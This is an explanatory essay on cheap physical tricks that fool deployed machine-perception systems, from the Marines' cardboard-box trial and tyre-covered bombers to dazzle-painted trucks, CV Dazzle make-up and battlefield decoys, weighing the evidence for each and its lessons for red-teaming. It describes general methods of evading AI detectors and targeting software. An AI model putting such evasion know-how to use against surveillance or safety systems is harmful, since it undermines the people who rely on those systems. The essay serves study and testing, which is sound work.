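# Low-tech physical deception of deployed machine perception, and what it implies for red-teaming

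## What cheap physical deception is, and how to judge the evidence for it

Machine perception is software that turns readings from cameras, radar or other sensors into judgements such as "person", "truck" or "aged 15". Armies use it to find targets, carmakers to automate steering and braking, schools to look for guns, and websites to estimate whether visitors are old enough to enter. People have hidden from these systems, misled them or stopped them with cardboard, tyres, paint, make-up, tape and traffic cones.

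These tricks matter for how developers test AI. Much of that testing uses fixed sets of altered images or attacks computed from the model. Developers also use red-teaming, in which people are authorised to try to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. If a cardboard box can do what the computed attacks did not, red teams may need different people. Whether they do depends on what the tricks defeated and how good the evidence is that they worked.

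### From sensor to human operator

A fielded system is a perception system in real use, including its sensors, software and human operators. It works as a chain of stages. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide the chain into perception, planning and control, and point out that each stage relies on the output of the one before. An early error therefore carries through to later stages, including braking.

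The chain starts with the sensors, which have different strengths and weaknesses. A camera records colour and fine detail but works poorly in low light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar measures distance and speed and works in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse.

The next part, the recogniser, finds objects in the sensor data and assigns them to classes. For each object it finds in a camera image, it produces a box around the object, a class label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on labelled examples rather than writing in a definition of "person", so it learns whatever regularities separate the people in those examples from everything else. Inputs unlike the examples are called out of distribution, and the confidence score is unreliable for them. It can be high for the wrong class,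 or low for an object that a person would easily recognise.

Errors of this kind can spread from one model to the rest of a system. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to their workings. Many of the vulnerabilities they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model let an invalid input through, the models and code after it behaved in ways no one had planned for, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

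Most deployed systems also link their detections over time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models and found that such systems commonly store a sign and its position from the first detection until the car has passed it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make the car register a fake one. Suppose a system gets ten independent chances to read a sign, and a trick spoils each reading with probability 0.9. The trick must work all ten times to hide the sign, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A trick that makes the car register a nonexistent sign has to work only once, so even if it works on each reading with probability 0.1, it succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These figures are only an illustration, and real readings are not independent.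 When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some published attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less.

Many vehicles also combine sensors. They may merge the raw data before recognition, or run a separate recogniser on each sensor and then match the results, for instance by checking whether the lidar's box around an object overlaps enough with the camera's. A photograph of a pedestrian has the right colours to fool a camera but the wrong shape to fool lidar, so combining the two should help. The size of the benefit is less certain than the engineering literature suggests. Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend combining sensors as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe.

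A decision rule then turns scores into action. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, where the system acts on every detection that scores above a set value and ignores the rest. A real object that scores below the threshold is a missed detection, and anything else that scores above it is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. For example, again with invented numbers, a camera over a gate records 1,000 objects in a night, of which 20 are people and 980 are animals, bushes and shadows. At a threshold of 0.5, the system detects 18 of the people, misses 2, and raises 49 false alarms. If the guards raise the threshold to 0.8 to reduce the false alarms, there are only 5 a night, but the system misses 8 people. An intruder who can lower their own score from 0.9 to 0.7 would escape detection at the 0.8 threshold but not at 0.5.

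The same arithmetic explains why so many alarms are false when the target is rare. At the 0.5 setting, the software correctly classifies 95% of the non-people, yet 49 of its 67 alarms are false. Many systems therefore have a human operator check alerts before anyone acts. The operator is part of the system, so a trick that gets past the recogniser may still not fool the operator.

### The definition and its limits

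Low-tech physical deception means changing a scene with cheap, ordinary methods so that a machine perception system misjudges it or acts wrongly. The attacker does no computation on the system's model.

"Changing the scene" excludes purely digital tricks, such as a teenager typing a false birth date into a form, which alters a record without involving a sensor. It also excludes jamming and lasers, which act on the sensor itself. Khan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between manipulating physical objects and interfering by laser beam, sound, radio or electromagnetic pulse. Unlike painting an object, such interference takes equipment and some knowledge of the sensor.

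These tricks require no computation on the model, unlike gradient attacks, which use the model itself to compute which small changes to the input raise its error most. The result of a gradient attack is usually called an adversarial example. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define the term more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, which can include a cardboard box. Most of the research they reviewed had narrowed the term to tiny, mathematically bounded changes to images that the model already handled correctly. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, but found no compelling example.

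Their best-known illustration is a stop sign. An attacker can spend much effort and expertise on a subtle pattern that makes a car's software misread the sign, and the pattern may still fail on the car in question. The attacker could instead knock the sign over. The recogniser then makes no labelling error, because there is no upright sign to read, but the car drives on. The definition includes "or acts wrongly" because counting only misjudgements would leave out some of the easiest tricks.

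*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from industry and academia, could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that guards computer networks, where outsiders cannot normally inspect or query the model. Neither paper is about cameras, and a careful attacker leaves few traces, so the finding is suggestive at most. Evtimov and colleagues, who looked at deployed products from the inside, reached a similar view that unsophisticated attacks were more probable and just as hard to defend against.

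A shirt printed with a pattern that hides the wearer from detection software may be cheap and takes no skill to wear, but it falls outside the definition because somebody had to run a model to find the pattern. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes clothing textures that a computer optimises so that software fails to detect the wearer throughout a walking video. The artist Simon Weckert has also made such a shirt. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he describes its colours and shapes as "optimised against the machine rather than the human eye". The camera's owner has the same problem however the pattern was found, but the difference matters for red-teaming. People with no machine-learning training could stumble on the cardboard box,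 but would be unlikely to come up with the optimised print.

The last thing that separates deception from ordinary error is intent. On 20 October 2025, police drew guns on a student holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. Omnilert's gun detector, which searches images from the school district's cameras, had flagged him. The state's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of the student's hand, and not the bag alone, triggered the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. The company also blamed the lighting on the bag. News stories around the world had described the error more simply, as software mistaking crisps for a gun.

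A human failure followed. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The inspector general noted that anyone who enlarged the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message.

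The students sued in November 2026, according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). Their complaint puts the software's score for a firearm at 90%, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The inspector general reported that Omnilert's human monitors filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district called for the police. A separate lawsuit alleges that the same product failed to spot a handgun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. No court has ruled on that claim. A higher threshold would make false alarms like the one at Kenwood rarer but misses more common. The Nashville complaint also cites camera placement, lighting and distance, which changing the threshold can't fix.

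The Kenwood alert was the same kind of error that a decoy causes, but it was an accident. It is some evidence of how easily such a system errs, but it doesn't show whether people can easily deceive one.

### Five kinds of deception

The kinds differ in what the deceiver wants and in where the chain breaks.

| Kind | What the deceiver does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Covers a real object or alters its look so that it goes unnoticed | Missed detection |
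| Decoy | Sets up an object or signal that passes for a real target | False alarm, and perhaps a wasted shot or patrol |
| Disguise | Changes the look of someone whom the system does detect | Wrong identity, age or class |
| Misleading scene or sign | Alters the surroundings from which a machine works out its path or its instructions | Wrong speed, route or stop |
| Triggering caution | Presents something for which the machine's safety rules require a halt | Needless stop |

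Hiding and decoys correspond to the "hiding" and "appearing" attacks in the vehicle-security literature. Triggering caution is different because it doesn't depend on a recognition error. If someone puts a traffic cone in front of a vehicle, the recogniser correctly reports a cone, and the vehicle stops because it follows a sensible rule. The weakness is in that rule, so a more accurate recogniser would not prevent the stop.

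### Four grades of evidence

Reports of these tricks range from controlled trials to photographs on social media, and they differ in what evidence they give that the trick had an effect.

The best evidence is a measured effect, where someone ran the system with and without the trick and counted the results. Wang and colleagues did this for computed attacks on traffic signs, over 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Some measurements are much thinner. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a writer walked past one consumer security camera in ordinary clothes and then in various shop-bought garments. Garments from two makers got her past undetected, but the same clothes failed against a program that works from the pose of the body. These results come from one walker and one camera, with no count of repeated trials.

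Test results can also become outdated. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) argues that there is no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing, and that even after testing, a new version of the software may undo the effect. Showing that an attack works also does not establish that it poses a risk. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found cases in which academics had beaten a production system but it was unclear who else would want to.

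Official statements come next, in which an army, ministry, regulator or company says that a trick worked or what it was for. These bodies often have access that outsiders lack, but they often have an interest in the answer too, so it matters who is speaking. In the Kenwood case, the school district first said that the detector had worked as intended, while the inspector general, a separate office, documented how the alert procedure had contributed to the mistake. A statement of purpose is weaker evidence than a statement of effect, since it records only what somebody hoped for.

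A single eyewitness account is weaker still. One person was there, or heard about it from someone who was, and others repeat the story until it seems to have many sources. The most famous case, in which US Marines hid under a cardboard box to creep up on a detector, has this grade of evidence.

The weakest evidence is observed use with unknown effect. For example, photographs of military trucks painted in bold stripes show that somebody thought the paint was worth the trouble, but not whether any recogniser ever missed such a truck.

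### Why the successes are the ones people hear about

All four grades suffer from a selection effect, because people retell the tricks that work and rarely report failures, such as a Marine whom the detector picked up at once.

A retest of computed attacks gives some idea of how much selective reporting can distort results. Wang and colleagues chose published sign attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, which made them the most likely to work on real cars. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%. Against the commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%. Part of that gap comes from the cars' memory for signs rather than from selective reporting. However, some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular car, including one whose original paper had reported a success rate below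 20%.

Swearingen, who makes anti-surveillance patterns, told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested, and that the hard part was finding one pattern that beats many models at once. So even if a pattern did "fool the AI" in a test, a buyer has almost no evidence that it will fool a particular street camera.

No one has gone back and checked cheap physical tricks on that scale, and selection probably biases the evidence in both directions. A hidden soldier whom the software never detects leaves no record in its logs. An army that fell for a decoy has reason to keep quiet about it, and so does the army that built the decoy and wants to reuse it. Anecdotes therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate. One well-documented success does show that a particular system had a particular vulnerability on a particular day. That is enough for a red team to work with,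 but a commander or regulator who wants to know how often the trick works also needs a count of the failures.

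## Hiding from a recogniser: boxes, branches, tyres and paint

### The Marines' trial

The story of the Marines and the cardboard box comes from Phil Root, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops experimental technology for the US military. He told it to Paul Scharre, who included it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), his book on AI and military power. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from the book. The machine was part of Squad X, a DARPA programme meant to give infantry squads robots and sensors that would detect people approaching.

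Root explained that people are harder to recognise than tanks because a person looks different when standing, walking or carrying a weapon, while a tank still looks like a tank when it moves. The engineers therefore needed examples, which a squad of Marines supplied by walking around in front of the machine for six days.

On the seventh day Root turned the exercise into a game. Any Marine who touched the robot before it detected them would win. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. Task & Purpose does not report what the other three did.

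The box and the tree covered the person, so a recogniser that processed one frame at a time had little evidence that anyone was there. A human guard would have become suspicious on seeing a box or a fir tree move. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, but in postures that had not occurred during the six days of walking. Their success is the clearest sign that the system had learned what walking Marines look like and very little else about people.

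Root was in a position to know what happened, since DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) names him as the programme's manager, and he had little reason to invent a failure of his own project. Still, the story depends on his account. DARPA's article describes field exercises in the Californian desert, with robots that carried cameras, ground radar and electronic surveillance equipment, but it does not mention the game. Task & Purpose does not say which sensors the robot was using that day, which matters because a cardboard box that blocks a camera's view may not block radar.

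All eight Marines succeeded, but the story doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it on the seventh day. A system that was working badly for everyone would have produced the same result. The sample is also small, so a trick that works only 69% of the time would still succeed every time in about one in twenty sets of eight attempts. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but at least four of these Marines went in pairs.

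The system was also still in development. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the results did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and the field has advanced considerably since then.

If the eight Marines came from the squad that had supplied the training data, as the story implies, they had spent six days seeing exactly what the machine was learning from. That would have let them guess, without any knowledge of machine learning, that the data included no somersaults. Most intruders, such as someone trying to get past a shop's security camera, don't get to see how the system was trained. Andrew Hall, a Marine staff sergeant who advised Squad X, told DARPA that trying the technology let Marines see what it could do and "more specifically, what it can't do".

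### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed odd coverings on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images soon showed that the coverings were tyres, on at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 aircraft, as The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported.

The War Zone inferred the purpose from the timing. Ukrainian drones had already attacked the base repeatedly without any tyres appearing. The tyres appeared just after the news that Ukraine had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that satellite navigation brings the adapted missile to the right area, where an infrared camera in the missile, called a seeker, looks for a match for a stored image of the target. Missiles of this type generally abandon the attack if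 they find no match. Tyres might break up an aircraft's infrared outline enough to prevent a match.

Such a seeker is a simpler recogniser than the one the Marines faced, since it compares the scene with a stored image and may not have learned from labelled examples. It has a similar weakness, because the match depends on the target still looking the way it did when someone prepared the image.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later lent this explanation some support. At a think-tank event in September 2024, she used the tyres as an example of how a small visual change can disrupt AI. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024).

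The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as confirmation of its theory, but Moore's quoted words don't go that far. She was talking about computer-vision models in general and the data they need. She named no missile, gave no error rate and did not say that tyres had ever made a weapon miss a bomber. Her command could have seen tests that outsiders have not, so her remark is fair evidence that some models fail on such images, but it is much weaker evidence that the tyres protected any aircraft.

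Others have described the tyres' purpose differently. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* quotes the Russian military correspondent Yuri Kotenok, who complained that officials had used tyres to protect aircraft from drones four years after the defence minister had called for hangars. He could as easily have meant protection from blast and fragments as from recognition.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) tested patches digitally added to aerial images of aircraft. Patches computed to fool the recogniser hid whole planes, but patches of random noise of about the same size had a much smaller effect. Covering part of an aircraft with something unusual may therefore not be enough to hide it. The comparison is loose, because a layer of tyres seen by an infrared seeker is very different from a square of noise pasted into a photograph.

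### What the strikes of June 2025 showed

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) identified tyres on the wings of aircraft under attack at the Olenya base. At another base, drones landed on two radar planes, one covered with tyres and the other with what looked like sandbags.

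Estimates of the damage vary widely. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft. The defence-intelligence company Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images from before and after it, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, 2 damaged and 8 possibly damaged (*Operation Spiderweb*, 2025). Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, mocked the tyres afterwards. He said they might stop some debris, but that fragments from even a small explosive easily pierce an aircraft's skin (Vialko, *Painted planes and tires couldn't save Russia's bombers*, 2025).

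The tyres did not save those aircraft, but the attack provides little evidence about whether tyres confuse software, because the drones were flown by people, who can recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, pilots outside Russia watched live video over Russian mobile-phone networks and steered the drones themselves. CEPA, another think tank, reached the same conclusion.

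The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and carried on along a planned route using artificial intelligence, and that their warheads went off on contact with a designated target. CSIS thinks the SBU had probably trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, to help pilots find weak points. If software picked out and hit a tyre-covered bomber without a pilot, that would be evidence against the tyres' effectiveness. However, CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone had carried out such a strike, and the SBU statement that Janes quotes doesn't identify the aircraft that the disconnected drones hit.

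Measuring the protection would require sending drones or missiles without pilots against both covered and bare aircraft and comparing how often each was hit. Russia evidently thought the tyres worth keeping for nearly two years, despite the work of removing them before every flight and the fuel they would add to any fire. Their use shows that commanders hoped the tyres would protect the aircraft, but not whether they did.

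### From dazzle ships to striped trucks

In 1917 the artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" camouflage to protect British ships by painting them in bold, clashing geometric shapes. The paint left the ships visible but made their speed and heading harder to judge through a periscope. A submarine's crew had to estimate both in order to aim a torpedo at the place where the ship would be when it got there. If the torpedo took a minute to arrive, misjudging the ship's speed by two knots would put the aim off by about 60 metres.

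Russia repainted warships in the Black Sea in 2023, around the time Ukraine began using British Storm Shadow missiles with image-matching seekers. Based on the timing, The War Zone thought the two were connected.

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began circulating on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), Newdick counted at least two designs, on two makes of heavy truck. Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American-made drone that reportedly costs about $6,000. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator chooses a target, which software may have flagged first, and the drone then completes the attack by itself. Russian bloggers wrote that the paint was meant to confuse such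 drones.

They hoped to stop the software on a camera drone from recognising a truck, whereas Wilkinson wanted to make a ship's heading hard to estimate through a periscope. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images used to train the software. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, said more cautiously that the patterns would certainly affect the detector's performance if they were missing from the training images.

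Both men explained why the paint could work, but neither reported a test. Its effect depends partly on the sensor. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, the researcher Branka Marijan said that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect engine heat. Paint would offer very little protection if the drones relied mainly on the thermal camera. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, added that some paints may also reduce a vehicle's heat signature, so photographs can't show whether the paint works.

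The other reason for doubt is that, as Humphreys himself said, a person can easily see through the disguise. His laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, wrote in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that people still flew battlefield drones remotely that July. A striped truck is more conspicuous to these operators than a green one. Newdick concluded that the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera, and that its users probably hope to avoid detection by drones searching for targets on their own.

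Whether an operator notices a disguised truck depends on what the operator watches. Someone who flies one drone and watches its video will notice a striped truck. Someone who oversees several drones at once, as RFE/RL suggests the Hornet could allow, may look closely only at what the software flags, and so may miss a truck it never flags. Operators who check alerts are therefore a better safeguard against false alarms than against the misses that hiding causes.

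The reports of June and July 2026 contain no measurements of the paint's effect, such as a comparison of how often drones overlooked painted and unpainted trucks. They contain explanations from outside experts and opinions from people with a stake in the answer. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop his units from burning the trucks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He offered no figures, and a commander would be unlikely to announce that the enemy's paint was working. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint also thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but said only combat would tell. His doubt deserves a little more weight because it went against his own side's interest.

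A spokesman for Brave1, an initiative behind many of Ukraine's battlefield inventions, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage", that Ukraine was continuously adapting, and that a human always authorised strikes. He declined to discuss specifics. His statement suggests that Ukrainian developers take such camouflage seriously enough to respond to it, but it doesn't show whether paint ever caused a drone to miss a truck.

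### The retraining cycle

Humphreys expects any one paint design to work only briefly, if it works at all. Developers can retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles, but the army can then change the paint, and they have to retrain it again. Moore had described the same problem with the tyres two years earlier. If it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, she said, and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, the training has achieved very little.

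How long a new paint pattern works depends on how quickly each side adapts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army repaints its trucks every 30 days, and the other side needs 7 days to photograph the new pattern, retrain its software and load it onto its drones. A pattern that fools the old software then works for 7 days out of every 30, or about 23% of the time. If retraining takes six months, as in Moore's example, the paint works all the time. To shorten the delay, Moore wanted people using the software in the field to be able to label new images and send them back to retrain the model, without waiting for a distant development team.

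Repainting a truck looks much cheaper than collecting thousands of images, which seems to favour the painter as long as each round of retraining deals with only one pattern. Retraining might instead cover many patterns at once. Newdick notes that developers can train such software quickly on computer-generated scenes. If those scenes showed trucks in many different colours and patterns, the software might learn to rely less on paint in general, and a new design would then gain the painter little. Newdick considered it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns.

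The paint could become a liability. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so developers could train a drone to look for the stripes. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022), a laboratory study of computed patterns, supports this idea. It used drone images of cars, vans, trucks and buses. Patches designed to hide the vehicles could fool a detector, but on average the patches were 24% more detectable than the vehicles themselves, and Van Etten questioned whether they should count as camouflage. Hand-painted trucks may behave differently, but they are also bold and unusual, which would make them easy to search for.

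Retraining, like lowering a confidence threshold, would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. Marijan warned that software tuned too aggressively to one pattern may start to flag similar things, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. A false alarm here could lead to an attack on civilians.

### Painted faces and patterned clothing

One design of face paint has already been through the same cycle. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey created CV (computer vision) Dazzle as a master's thesis at New York University, using make-up and hairstyles to stop software from finding a face. *CV Dazzle* (Harvey, 2011) describes it as camouflage that people can still perceive.

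Harvey targeted the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used program for finding faces in images. It examines an image region by region, testing each in a series of stages for areas that are darker than their neighbours in the way they usually are on a face. The program discards a region as soon as it fails one stage, which makes it fast but means that a face has to pass every stage. Bold make-up could disrupt the expected pattern of light and dark and cause the program to discard the face.

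CV Dazzle attacked detection, which finds a face, rather than recognition, which works out whose face it is. Software can't identify a face it hasn't found. Many products relied on the same detector, so one weakness affected all of them.

That advantage disappeared when the industry changed its software. Harvey writes that security companies gradually stopped using the Viola-Jones detector between about 2013 and 2016, and that the original designs no longer work as active camouflage. An archived version of the project's website, CV Dazzle, includes advice to journalists not to expect those designs to defeat deep neural networks, which replaced the detector. Newer detectors learn many more cues from far larger collections of faces, so they are less likely to depend on a fixed series of contrasts. Harvey made two more designs in 2020 with the stated aim of breaking neural-network face recognition,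 but this aim alone does not show how often they succeed.

Later reports of success are mostly anecdotes. A writer for Vice (2020) put on dazzle make-up and found that an iPhone would no longer unlock, even though its face recognition reportedly uses depth as well as contrast. This involved only one person and one phone. It also makes sense for a phone to reject doubtful matches, since admitting a stranger is worse than asking the owner for a passcode. Operators of surveillance cameras may accept weaker matches and have a person check them, so a face that fails to unlock a phone could still trigger an alert. In the same article, the artist Rowlands acknowledged that newer iPhones were much more likely to identify a face despite make-up.

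Clothing gives equally uneven results. The garments in the Mozilla Foundation's test failed against the pose-reading program, probably because a print changes the colours and textures of clothes but not the position of the wearer's arms and legs. Zhou and colleagues' clothing succeeded, but its design was optimised by computer, so it is not evidence that an ordinary bold print, or make-up chosen by eye, would work.

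John Magee, a computer scientist at Clark University, told Communications of the ACM that anyone who goes out in face paint will draw attention to themselves, which is the same drawback striped trucks have when people are watching. The make-up also has to prevent detection or recognition altogether, whereas passing as an older person at an online age check requires the software to find the face and then misjudge its age.

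### Why people see what the software misses

Once a recogniser has learned enough cues to sort its training examples, further training does little to make it learn others. Suppose, as a much simplified example, that a developer trains software on photographs in which every army truck is green and has a clear truck-shaped outline, and nothing else has both features. The software starts at −4 and adds 3 points for green, 3 for a truck-shaped outline and 1 for wheels. It then converts the total, *z*, into a confidence score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

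An ordinary truck has all three cues, so its total is 3 and its score is about 0.95. If paint covers the green and breaks up the outline, only the wheels still count, so the total falls to −3 and the score to about 0.05. The wheels are still visible, but the software gives them little weight because colour and outline already separated the trucks from everything else in training. Testing on more photographs of green trucks would not have revealed the problem, since the software would have scored well on all of them. Scharre calls trusting such scores "mistaking performance for competence".

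Real recognisers use far more cues than this, and their developers usually can't list them, but the example still fits what Root described. The Squad X system learned from six days of walking, which didn't require it to recognise a person rolling along the ground. The box hid the usual cues entirely, leaving only its movement and the giggling from inside. A person who knows that boxes don't move by themselves can work out that somebody is inside. Likewise, someone who sees a striped vehicle driving along a supply road can tell that it is a truck without having seen that paint before.

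Training on a wider range of examples would help, but it isn't always desirable in a weapon. De Cubber told RFE/RL that military software has to be tightly limited in what it treats as a target. A developer who trains it on military buses would not want it to treat school buses as targets too. A narrow category helps protect civilian vehicles, but it also makes the software more likely to miss a repainted military one.

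## Decoys: objects built to be taken for real targets

A decoy supplies the cues that a recogniser relies on and that hiding removes. On the invented truck detector in the previous section, a green plywood cut-out of a truck, with no wheels, would total 2 points and score about 0.88. The detector scores only appearance, so the cut-out doesn't need to work as a truck, and the two features with the most weight are easy to build.

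US military doctrine defines a decoy as an imitation meant to "deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation", as quoted by the European army cooperation body Finabel (2025). A dummy tank might therefore fool a camera's software, the analyst who looks at the picture, or both.

A decoy can succeed even if the other side later recognises it, because a missile fired at a wooden rocket launcher can't be used again. Hiding under a cardboard box, by contrast, fails once a sensor finds the soldier. But a decoy has to match whatever the other side checks. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists ten maxims that the CIA drew up in 1981, including that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. For example, a plywood truck that looks real on camera may not look real on radar.

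### Kosovo and the disputed tank counts

In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Serbian forces for 78 days, partly to stop their campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. The Serbs hid their tanks and set out dummies. As the war ended, US military leaders said air strikes had destroyed half of the 300 Serbian tanks in Kosovo. According to Haun (2019), *Attacking Fielded Forces*, NATO's commander soon reduced the estimate to 110, and a reassessment in September 1999 put it at 93 tanks hit, of which 26 were total losses. The Serbian commander had admitted to losing 13.

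These counts measured different things. In May 2000 Newsweek reported only 14 destroyed tanks, based on a draft by investigators who had searched the ground for wrecks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) objects that they reached some sites three months after the strikes, by which time the Serbs had towed away anything they could repair. NATO's 93 included damaged vehicles, and its analysts accepted a pilot's claim only if at least one other source supported it. The magazine is not neutral, since it belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force. The Serbian general who gave the figure of 13 is also unreliable, since he claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aeroplanes.

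NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which The Independent published, is a better guide than these totals to how often pilots bombed decoys. Analysts accepted 93 strikes as hits, found that 19 were duplicate reports, identified nine targets as decoys, and could not confirm the other 60 strikes. Strikes on known decoys therefore made up 5% of the total. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%. The evidence is too weak to say where in that range the true figure lies.

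The dummies that did draw bombs fooled people. Haun flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, staying above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire and searching for targets by eye and with binoculars. He writes that decoys were hard to tell from real vehicles at that height, so pilots often attacked whatever they found. He defends this as sensible when targets are rare and bombs plentiful, because wasting a few bombs is better than letting a real tank escape. Critics had questioned the judgement of pilots including Haun, but his argument holds whoever makes it. Because pilots attacked even when unsure, a bomb on a dummy doesn't prove that the pilot thought it was real. Haun adds that decoys could matter more in future, as air forces come to depend on a limited supply of expensive guided weapons.

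### Dummy launchers and inflatable tanks in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, including HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that was hitting Russian depots from 50 miles away. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the decoys had drawn at least ten of the missiles within a few weeks.

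Few stories about decoys include a count of their effects, as this one does, but the count comes from one anonymous official on the side that gained from it. The official did not say how many decoys the drones had flown past without a missile following. A US diplomat gave the account some indirect support by saying that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, which was 16 at that point. Russian officers may have mistaken wooden launchers for real ones, or they may have exaggerated, as the newspaper noted they had often done before. If the decoys worked as the official described, they deceived the people who watched the drones' video and chose the targets. Nothing in the report suggests that software identified the targets.

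Russia now uses dummies on a much larger scale. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that it has imported about €110 million worth of imitation aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and rocket launchers, mostly from China. The customs code on the shipments indicates plastic sheeting. Brüggmann writes that the best inflatables also imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. Such dummies could mislead both a machine and the person reading its display. The import figures show how much Russia values the dummies, but not how many drones or shells they have drawn.

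Some decoys plainly fail. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* published drone video of a dummy launcher, left conspicuous to draw human drone operators' attention away from better-hidden real weapons. The launcher was already labelled a fake when the video became public, so somebody on the Ukrainian side had recognised it, but it may still have wasted some of their time.

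### Foam and wooden drones

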